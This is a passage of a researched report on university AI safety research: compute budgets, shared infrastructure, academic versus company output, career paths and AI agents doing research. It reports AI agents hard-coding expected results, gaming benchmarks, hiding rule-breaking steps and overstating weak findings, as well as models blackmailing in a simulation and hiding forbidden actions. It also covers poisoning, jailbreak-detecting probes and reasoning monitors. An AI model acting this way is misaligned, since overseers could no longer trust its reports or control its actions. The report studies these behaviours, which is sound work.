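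Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could also use about four GPUs at a time. In the same survey, 85 per cent had no budget for renting computers online, so in that narrow respect the Harvard students were better off than most academic researchers.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. Four may be an underestimate, since only about 17 per cent of the papers gave a figure. Hao and colleagues also compared some papers with survey answers from their first authors, and 46 per cent of these authors had used more GPUs than their papers reported,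 partly for experiments they left out.

The same survey suggests that students are limited more by time than by hardware. The median project had four contributors, like many Harvard groups, but took about four months, while Harvard allowed one month.

More hardware seems to help a little. Hao and colleagues found a modest relationship between the number of GPUs used for a paper and its citations, and a stronger one between total computing power and citations. The hardware may not be the cause, because well-equipped universities also have famous professors and good connections. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language processing conferences.

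### What $500 buys

A model's weights usually take up two bytes per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes of memory and fits easily on one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Running a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens (words or pieces of words) of existing text takes about 2*ND* arithmetic operations, and training it on them takes about 6*ND*. To convert operations into time, the estimates below assume 200 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's rated maximum, because student code is rarely efficient.

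Probing is almost free. If a student records activations for 10,000 sentences of 50 tokens each, the model processes 500,000 tokens, which takes

2 × 8 billion × 500,000 / 200 trillion = 40 seconds.

The activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B come to about 80 megabytes, so a student can train a probe on them using a laptop. Downloading the model takes longer than training the probe.

Steering takes more computing time because the model has to generate answers one token at a time. Testing 50 combinations of layer and steering strength on 200 prompts, with 200-token answers, produces two million tokens. That takes about half an hour if the GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second. At this rate, the group that tested introspection could have afforded more than the ten concepts it used.

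A fine-tuning dataset of 6,000 examples, each 500 tokens long, contains three million tokens. One pass through it takes about 12 minutes and costs 55 cents. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, reports that the training service Tinker charges $0.44 per million tokens for a model of this size, and that for small models it costs roughly two to four times as much as renting a GPU. The same run would cost $1.32 on Tinker, which is 2.4 times the 55-cent estimate and within that range.

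Groups that only send questions to a model pay by the token. On 7 November 2026, one provider charged $0.135 per million input tokens and $0.54 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, according to *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026). At those prices, a 500-token question with a 300-token answer costs about 0.023 cents, so $500 buys more than two million such exchanges. At a hundred times the price, $500 would still buy over 20,000.

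| Experiment | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Record activations for a probe, 8-billion-parameter model | 3 cents |
| Try 50 steering settings on 200 prompts | $1.50 |
| Fine-tune one copy on 3 million tokens | $0.55 on a rented GPU, $1.32 on Tinker |
| Fine-tune 175 copies | $96 on rented GPUs, $231 on Tinker |
| Ask gpt-oss-120b 100,000 questions | $23 |
| Rent enough GPUs for a 405-billion-parameter model for a day | About $1,050 |

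A Harvard group trained 175 copies to find its backdoor threshold, so a study of that size would have fitted within the budget with room for mistakes.

Real projects cost several times these amounts because code crashes, groups rerun experiments with better controls, and a rented GPU costs the same while a student reads an error message. Using older hardware partly offsets this. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the A100, an earlier chip that is still adequate for models of this size, at $1.35 an hour, so $500 buys 370 hours.

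The Harvard groups had at most three weeks between proposal and deadline. To spend $500 in that time, a group would have had to run an H100 for almost nine hours a day, so it is not surprising that most spent much less. An earlier start would have helped them more than a larger budget.

Even a group with money may be unable to rent GPUs. In early 2026, GPUs for immediate rental were sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in five months. If all the groups in a class look for GPUs in the week before a deadline, they might find none.

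### What stays out of reach

Training a leading model from scratch is beyond any budget in the first table. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Even with code twice as fast as the students', that is 25 million hours on an H100, or about $69 million at the October 2026 price, not counting failed attempts. Allen and Taufer report that the compute used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, which is more than a fivefold increase each year. They add that the research group Epoch AI identified no notable model from a university in 2024.

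Large-scale reinforcement learning is also too expensive. In this method, a model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model trains on 800 million tokens. On Tinker, that would cost $352 for an 8-billion-parameter model, plus the cost of generating the attempts. A group could afford 500 such tasks, which would cost about $18 to train on. That is enough to study whether a small model learns to exploit a badly designed grader, but not to reproduce what happens when a company trains a much larger model on tasks that take an agent hours.

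### Borrowing larger machines

Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs and in practice usually sixteen. Renting sixteen H100s costs about $44 an hour, which would use up a Harvard group's whole budget in half a day. But students can experiment on the model for free through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF keeps large open models loaded and lets many researchers use the same copy.

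Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain how this works in *NNsight and NDIF*. The student writes an experiment in Python on a laptop, using the NNsight library. NNsight records the steps as a graph instead of running them immediately. The graph specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results. NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF, whose server runs the student's steps between the model's own and returns only the values the student chose to save.

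Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use three lines of code to give three neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B a value of 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the output, producing "lie" instead of "truth", for instance. A student can test a method like this on a small model and then send it to a large one by changing little more than the model's name, although they have to find the relevant neurons again.

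The graph has to follow the order of the calculation. A student cannot use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because the value at layer 20 depends on layer 10, but they can save the value from one run and insert it in another.

The service addresses a shortage of interpretability research on more capable models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those written since February 2023 used models scoring under 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. They attribute this partly to the engineering needed to run large models. The survey is now over two years old, and small models such as Llama 3.1 8B score well above 40 per cent, so a student can now work with a better model than most of those papers used.

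Users of NDIF's computers need an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, though anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. Because users share one copy of a model, NDIF suits experiments on activations better than retraining, which would change the weights for everyone. The large models may also be old (Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024), although NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says users can have other models loaded on demand.

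Some courses receive donated credits for fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announces grants of $250 per student for classes that use the company's Tinker service. Students supply the data and training code, and the training runs on the company's GPUs. At Huynh's price, $250 pays for training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 570 million tokens. Access from Thinking Machines partly supported the homework, demonstrations and student projects in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025).

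A donated tool can still influence which experiments students run. Tinker fine-tuned models only with LoRA when it launched in autumn 2025, so a group that relied on it could not have trained all the weights. Harvard's project on subliminal learning lacked full fine-tuning as a control.

University clusters have no such restriction, if students can get onto them. At Harvard, the Kempner Institute's *Annual Report* (2025) describes a project that fine-tuned a model on 16 of its H100s, which would cost about $1,050 a day to rent. An educator elsewhere, quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), said that students want to do interesting things but "we just don't have the GPU access". Even at universities with a cluster, researchers often take up most of it and classes compete for the rest. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025)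 gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three. That is plenty on an ordinary day but may not be enough in the week when projects are due. The Center for AI Safety has also offered safety researchers free time on its own cluster.

The largest public programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, which began as a pilot in 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on government-funded supercomputers and credits from companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the programme had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

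A teacher can apply for computing time for a whole class. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, works through a request for 150 students who each need at least half an A100 for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 hours in all. Each student's 20 hours would cost about $27 at the price of a full A100. A Harvard group of three could rent about 120 hours per person, so a request like Dahan's would support a good exercise but only a modest research project.

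NAIRR's timetable is awkward for a one-term course. Dahan says applicants hear within three months and then wait one to three weeks for their accounts. A professor who teaches in January would therefore need to apply by September, before any student has proposed a project. A start-up allocation works better for an idea that comes up in the third week of term. It takes no more than two weeks to review and lasts up to three months. Everyone who uses the machines must be in the United States, and the course has to provide most of its own technical support.

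NAIRR is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. The money pays for coordination, a single website and help for users. Of these, smaller universities may need the help most, because free machines have not reached everyone equally. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources and used about three quarters of the computing time.

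### What money cannot buy

None of these services gives a student the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini. A fellow with $16,000 a month can ask a closed model more questions than a student with $500, but neither can record its activations, search its training data for the source of a behaviour, or read the company's logs of what its agents did during training. The credits that Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to NAIRR also pay only for use of the models.

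Some companies have sold fine-tuning of closed models. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to produce emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Customers can query the fine-tuned model but cannot compare its weights with the original's.

Open-weight models do not always come with their training data. Meta has not published Llama's, so a student can find out where the network stores a fact but not how often that fact appeared in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the data for its OLMo models. For a question about how training produces a behaviour, a weaker model with public data may be the better choice.

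Outsiders can't access the internals of closed models mainly because the companies choose not to allow it. NNsight shows that outsiders can alter a model's internal calculations while its owner keeps the weights. The Bau Lab at Northeastern, which helped create NDIF, describes this as a middle ground between closed and open models. A company could host its own model this way. It might reasonably fear that competitors would use saved activations to copy the model, but it could limit what users save and how many requests they make.

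### Do small-model results hold for larger models?

Results from small models sometimes hold for larger ones. In the 2025 poisoning study by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, about the same number of corrupt documents was enough to poison a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion. A student who tested only the smallest model would therefore have got the right answer for one about 22 times larger. But the leading closed models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

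The Harvard group that attacked Google's Gemma 3 models had the opposite experience, since its attack failed on all but the smaller versions.

The two results may differ because poisoning exploits how a model learns from repeated examples, which may be much the same at any size, while resisting an attack may require an ability that the smaller models lack. If so, findings about how training works should transfer to larger models more often than findings about what a model can do. Two cases are not enough to establish this, and Google may also have trained the larger Gemma models differently from the smaller ones.

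Students can afford to repeat a fine-tuning experiment on models of several sizes. Gemma 3 comes in versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, 44 billion in total. Cost is roughly proportional to size, so fine-tuning all four costs about five and a half times as much as fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model. With three million tokens of data, fine-tuning all four would cost about $3, and making ten copies of each would cost about $30. With LoRA, fine-tuning the largest requires no more memory than a single H100 has. For experiments on activations, students can use NDIF to study models with up to 405 billion parameters for free.

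The check is most informative if the group writes down a prediction for the largest model before running it, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

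## How does university work compare with work inside AI companies?

Universities publish more AI safety papers than AI companies do, but other researchers cite the companies' papers far more often. Company researchers can also examine the internals of models that students can only query.

### Papers and citations

The best count of safety papers by type of institution comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They then used a language model to pick out the safety papers, which they defined broadly as technical and policy work that identifies or reduces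 harm from AI or makes models more reliable, before or after release. This definition includes studies of bias in hiring, for example.

By this definition, the universities had 795 safety papers and the companies had 383. Because many papers have authors at several institutions, Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit by each institution's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper and half the citations. Counted this way, the universities had roughly 430 safety papers, or 12 per cent of their generative AI papers, and the companies had roughly 240, or 16 per cent of theirs.

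The order reverses for citations, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each having far more for safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the average company paper had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22. The true gap is probably wider, because the data omit citations for OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000, more than all of MIT's generative AI papers combined.

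This doesn't show that company research is better. People who build on a company's model tend to cite the paper that introduced it, whatever they think of the science. Companies can also choose what to release, and research they don't publish can't lower their citation average. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and mention a press report that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

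Eleven famous institutions are also a poor sample of the field. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers AI preprints of every kind, not only those on safety. Among the 2024 papers whose authors' employers were known, 64 per cent came only from academia, 8 per cent only from industry, and 27 per cent from both. Employers were unknown for another 9,720 papers, 29 per cent of that year's total.

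Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defined safety more narrowly than Strauss and colleagues but searched more widely. The definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and puts work on discrimination or privacy under ethics. Of 69,290 papers at ten leading conferences, the share on safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,290. The 2025 figure alone exceeds the total Strauss and colleagues found at eleven institutions in just over five years. Much of the difference must come from the field's growth and from universities outside their list, but Silva counted papers by conference, not employer, so the two effects cannot be separated.

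Fellowships are hard to classify in any such comparison. If a MATS fellow with no university post wrote a paper with a mentor at Google DeepMind, Strauss and colleagues' method would count the mentor's share as Google's and omit the fellow's.

### Which subjects each side studies

Companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, while most of the influential work on ethics and bias comes from universities. To see who studies AI in use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "clinician" and "phishing". With credit divided among authors, they found these numbers:

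| Subject | Six universities | Five companies | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

The companies do more than their share of work on invented facts and coding errors, which customers notice, and much less on misinformation and medicine. This fits Strauss and colleagues' view that commercial incentives shape the research. But the high-risk subjects they searched for make up only 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies', so academics neglect these subjects almost as much, even though they have no product to protect. One likely reason is that only the companies hold the records of how people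 use their models.

Silva argues that AI companies also influence what counts as safety. Developers' frameworks for restricting models mostly set thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions in covering discrimination. Silva thinks these frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the tests affect which research gets funding and acceptance.

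In Silva's study, only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. This is partly because each paper could belong to only one class, and a paper mainly about racial bias would go under ethics. Publication venues are better evidence of a divide, since three ethics conferences publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers but 55 per cent of those that focus on race. A student at Columbia in 2018 could have studied fairness and *Superintelligence* in one course, but would now probably submit papers on them to different conferences.

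### What each side can do that the other cannot

A company can study a model while it is still in training and investigate what went wrong after release. Anthropic's interpretability team has examined cases in which the company's models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, but outsiders can read only the published account.

Companies can also find out whether a method is cheap enough to use. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a monitor that costs as much to run as Gemini would double Google's budget for running the model. Probes are attractive because they add almost nothing to the cost. Nanda's team tested whether simple tools could recognise harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The models often complied, but about 99.9 per cent of the time a probe could still detect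 the harmful request from their activations.

Nanda warned that that figure would impress people more than it should. Attackers had had little practice against such probes, so nobody knew how accurate the probes would remain under attack. A university group can invent a better probe and attack it in the laboratory, but the company will be the first to see how it holds up against millions of users.

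A university's main advantage is that its researchers can reach conclusions a company would not want. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues that high-stakes decisions should depend on smaller models that people can fully understand, not on neural networks. A company that sells large language models is unlikely to adopt this as its research programme. But a company does not determine what its researchers find. Rich Caruana, who has shown that small, understandable models can match neural networks in healthcare, works at Microsoft, and Anthropic has published the results of a simulation in which its own models resorted to blackmail. However, a company can decide not to publish its findings, and Strauss and colleagues note that academics who work with a company often need its approval to publish.

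University researchers also have more freedom to check a popular result or spend years on a question with no obvious use, although grants and conference deadlines limit this freedom. They work near people who know about law, medicine and biology. In Bau Lab's *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), David Bau, whose laboratory runs Northeastern's course, argues for drawing on their knowledge.

In December 2025, Bau asked a coding agent to improve a web page that draws fractals. The program grew from 780 lines to more than 18,500 and worked well, but he understood perhaps a tenth of it. He expects the same to happen in medicine, law and finance, where AI systems may learn things that no human knows. Interpretability might recover some of that knowledge in a usable form, he argues, but a computer scientist who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a medical model has little chance of telling a discovery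 from a mistake, so the team also needs someone who knows what doctors already know.

The best example so far of people learning superhuman knowledge from a model comes from DeepMind. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for positions that AlphaZero, the company's chess program, could solve and grandmasters could not. They extracted the concepts behind its moves and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. Nanda knew of no other case like it, and thought chess was an easier subject for this than most. DeepMind brought in the experts it needed for one project, but a university already employs specialists in hundreds of subjects, who can suggest questions that a company would not have thought of.

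### Where interpretability methods come from

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says Chris Olah was one of the first people to try to understand everything inside a neural network systematically. Amodei admits that his account reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A history written from a university would give more space to people such as Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who described linear probes in 2016, and Bau, who was a doctoral student at MIT when he and his colleagues did their experiment with pictures of bedrooms. Anthropic developed the attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders that MIT's reading group now teaches.

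Many methods have no single origin. A recent example is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how small changes in one set of quantities, here a layer's activations, would change another set. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text, weighting each position equally. Some positions are very noisy and can give the average the wrong sign. For example, if one entry in the table is 2 at ninety positions and −30 at ten noisy ones, its average is −1.2.

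Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version, which Kola Ayonrinde developed in the Anthropic Fellows Program. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weighting mostly removes the bad clusters. The new lens also uses ideas from the R-lens, an improvement that someone had posted on LessWrong. The R-lens uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique published in 2015 by researchers in Berlin, most of them at a university or a public research institute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code, with a demonstration on an open-weight model, so a student could improve the method further.

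In this case an academic technique reached a company through an online forum and a fellowship, and then went back to the public. In a tally of papers by institution, the last step would count toward Anthropic's total.

### Do the longer questions now fall to universities?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to have the very ambitious aim of breaking a network down into understandable parts and explaining how they produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

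One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers need tools that inspect activations. The team also has real incidents to investigate. Researchers have found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they are having more success translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

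Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues said they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and that they chose those problems based on what their team was best placed to do.

Nanda's own early work shows why the older aim was attractive. He took a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and worked out from its weights how it got its answers. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 2 is the right answer. A network can add angles by multiplying and subtracting, because

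cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

This is a full explanation because a person can check why the method works for every pair of numbers. Nanda hoped to get much further with language models, but told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the ambitious version "just hasn't worked out very well". He now doubts that any method, including interpretability, can guarantee that a model is not deceptive.

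Comparative advantage suggests that universities should take up the research that AI companies have dropped. One complication is that the companies still do some basic research themselves. Anthropic is continuing some work on how models think and generalise, and in August 2026 Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, were still studying a model with a single layer. They wanted to identify connections that look meaningful but are useless or harmful to the model. These connections arise because a network represents more concepts in its activations than it can keep separate.

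Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, also continues to work on basic questions. It recently reported that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that only a few neurons matter at any moment. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but regretted that outsiders do not know whether such techniques apply to the companies' closed models.

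More seriously, the companies turned away partly because the problem was so hard. A university group that takes it on will have fewer people and less computing power than they did. Still, work that seems unlikely to produce results in 18 months may do so in ten years, and someone should be trying. The questions that suit universities best need only a small model, like Nanda's clock arithmetic or Turner and colleagues' single layer, because a student working on them loses almost nothing by being outside a company. Most of these questions are too big for a one-term course and better suited to a doctorate.

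### Company staff in the classroom

People from AI companies also take part in the courses. Harvard's course is linked to OpenAI through Barak and through Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who took part in a session in 2026. Goodfire staff helped with Stanford's course. Goodfire may not stay independent of the large laboratories, since OpenAI has held talks with it about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026).

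When the head teaching fellow wrote about the Harvard course on LessWrong, one reader welcomed the course but saw its closeness to OpenAI as a risk. OpenAI had written on its alignment blog about developing and deploying AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The reader thought this was about as dangerous as building mirror-image bacteria, a hypothetical form of life that immune systems might not recognise. The reader worried that courses like Harvard's would neglect such dangers and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies.

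Another reader replied that a link with OpenAI was not a problem as long as the instructor made clear that many reasonable people find what the AI companies do highly irresponsible. This reader was more concerned that the people most worried about AI rarely get to teach such courses, because few of them hold posts in computer science departments.

Harvard's students had a session on the subject in 2025, so the first reader was wrong to suspect that the course would leave it out. The standard in the reply is harder to meet, because a student can know where a professor works without hearing why anyone objects to it. The student who thought the 2025 course treated industry research as beyond question had apparently not heard enough from critics.

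Companies' influence over what students choose to study is harder to notice than bias in a lecture. If companies supply the guest speakers, the newest papers, the project ideas and the best-paid jobs, students may end up studying what the companies study without anyone telling them to. A course could counter this by inviting someone like Rudin, or by pairing company papers with outside attempts to refute their results. Excluding company staff would be a mistake, because they know things about the strongest models that nobody else can teach.

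### A doctorate, a fellowship or a job?

People in the field disagree about whether a newcomer should spend years on a doctorate. Nanda is the best-known sceptic. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2025, quotes him as calling it "completely false" that people need to finish a PhD. Nanda sees a doctorate as a place to gain skills and advises students to leave as soon as something better comes along. He was running a team at Google DeepMind at 26. By 80,000 Hours' count, he had mentored about 50 people in four years, and seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies.

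*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* adds that a doctorate takes three to seven years, that supervision is often poor, and that employers in the field care little about credentials. As evidence, it cites the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, who have no graduate degrees, but two exceptional people are weak evidence about what would be best for a typical newcomer. The length of the degree is a stronger argument. Someone who applies in December 2026 will start in about September 2027 and finish between 2030 and 2034, and people who expect very capable AI before then doubt that the degree will be much use.

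Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the research non-profit FAR.AI, made the fullest case for doctorates in *more people getting into ai safety should do a phd* (2024). He argued that the alternatives are usually much worse at training research leads, the people who decide what a team should work on. He thought many complaints about doctorates were about open-ended research, which is frustrating anywhere. But he did not think most people in AI safety needed a doctorate, and said it was not the best preparation for most roles.

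Nanda and Gleave therefore disagree less than their advice suggests. Both value a doctorate more as training than for the title, but they differ over whether people can learn to choose good research questions equally well elsewhere. A doctoral student has time to pick a bad question, find that out, and pick another, while a fellow chooses from a list of mentors' pitches. But this time is only valuable if the supervisor notices the student's mistakes, and a fellow who sees a mentor every week may get more help than a student whose professor is often away.

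Many people do both, and most of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 already had a graduate degree. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 with recent fellows in mind, recommends that even people who would prefer a job apply. Jobs in AI safety are hard to get, a doctorate is often better than doing research alone on short grants, and anyone who misses the yearly deadline has to wait another year. Applicants who get a better offer in the meantime can turn down the PhD.

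Northeastern's course lets a doctoral student in law or biology join an interpretability team for a term without changing subject or employer. For a student who knows a field that the companies neglect, finishing the doctorate may be more useful than leaving it to compete for one of 120 places at MATS.

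## What is a student project worth when AI agents can do it?

Reproducing a published figure, the main exercise in the Harvard and Stanford courses, suited teachers because it was hard to do and easy to grade. AI agents, which write and run experiments with little human help, have made it much easier. If a paper comes with working code, the leading agents can now rerun it almost every time. They are less reliable when the code is missing, and even less reliable when the question is open and they haven't been told what would count as an answer.

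### How much agents can replicate

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data behind 39 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences and asked for particular results. The best agent got all 39 right and the runners-up got 38. In a small randomised study with 20 other papers, people who worked with an agent took less than half as long as people who worked alone. A fifth of the solo attempts were still unfinished after three hours.

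Those 39 papers all had code that someone had already shown to work. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, took 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and gave four agents whatever the papers' authors had released:

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
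| Data only | 33 | 5 (15%) |

All four agents ran on cheaper models, well behind the leading ones, so a student who subscribes to a leading model can probably get better results. Salunkhe and colleagues mention that by 2019 a researcher named Raff had tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and had succeeded with 162. His papers and time limits were very different from the agents', but his success rate of 64 per cent, against their 15, suggests that a patient person still had an advantage over these models. The agents failed in two ways that teachers will have seen in students. They gave up early, using on average only 29 per cent of the available GPU time in failed attempts, and their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

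In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues gave agents a task very close to the Harvard and Stanford exercise. They blacked out one figure in a paper and gave an agent an hour and a seventh of a GPU to regenerate it, on a smaller scale if necessary. They made 310 of these tasks from 100 papers and trained their own agent, Faraday, to direct a larger coding agent. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 per cent of the tasks from fields it had not trained on.

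How the other agents fell short matters more to teachers. They were more inclined than Faraday to write the expected output straight into the code or to take shortcuts that made the result look better. A hard-coded curve can match the published one perfectly, so a grader who only compares curves would give it full marks. Falck and colleagues had a second agent inspect the code, with the option of rerunning it. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), which covers twelve attempts at four papers, likewise warns against accepting an agent's final message as evidence that a replication worked.

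Agents have also made replications plentiful. In summer 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, invited people to point coding agents at papers from the ICML conference and publish a log of each attempt. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge counted 266 papers as fully reproduced and found at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

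This weakens one argument for student replications, which is that nobody else has time to do them. But somebody still has to work out why two teams disagree about the same paper, and any of those 242 disagreements would make a better term project than another replication.

### Agents on safety experiments

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents do original research on the scale of a student project. They chose ten language model faults, such as flattery, deception and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small open-weight model, and tested each method with about half an hour of training on one GPU. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to two days.

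The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

so raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 earned 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved a benchmark they had never seen.

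Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents would have cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting GPUs. The 28 researchers earned $150 an hour each. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

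The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of research. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, while people supplied only about four ideas per fault. Even if all the ideas were equally good and their scores differed only because of measurement noise, the best of 150 would score roughly 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.0 for the best of four. But the agents were allowed 150 attempts because each one takes few resources, and a student can't match that.

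Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs, or about 38, and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. A person could review 38 runs, provided that something had flagged them first.

Agents do much worse when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 in model fees for each. They asked the original researchers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested reasonable hypotheses on tiny or invented datasets, then presented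 weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out faults in the design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an agent had written them, and stronger models have since come out. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026), a more recent study, supports the same conclusion. It reports that the best results still come from agents working with people, and that the human contribution matters most when a project is taking shape.

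### Teachers move the test into the room

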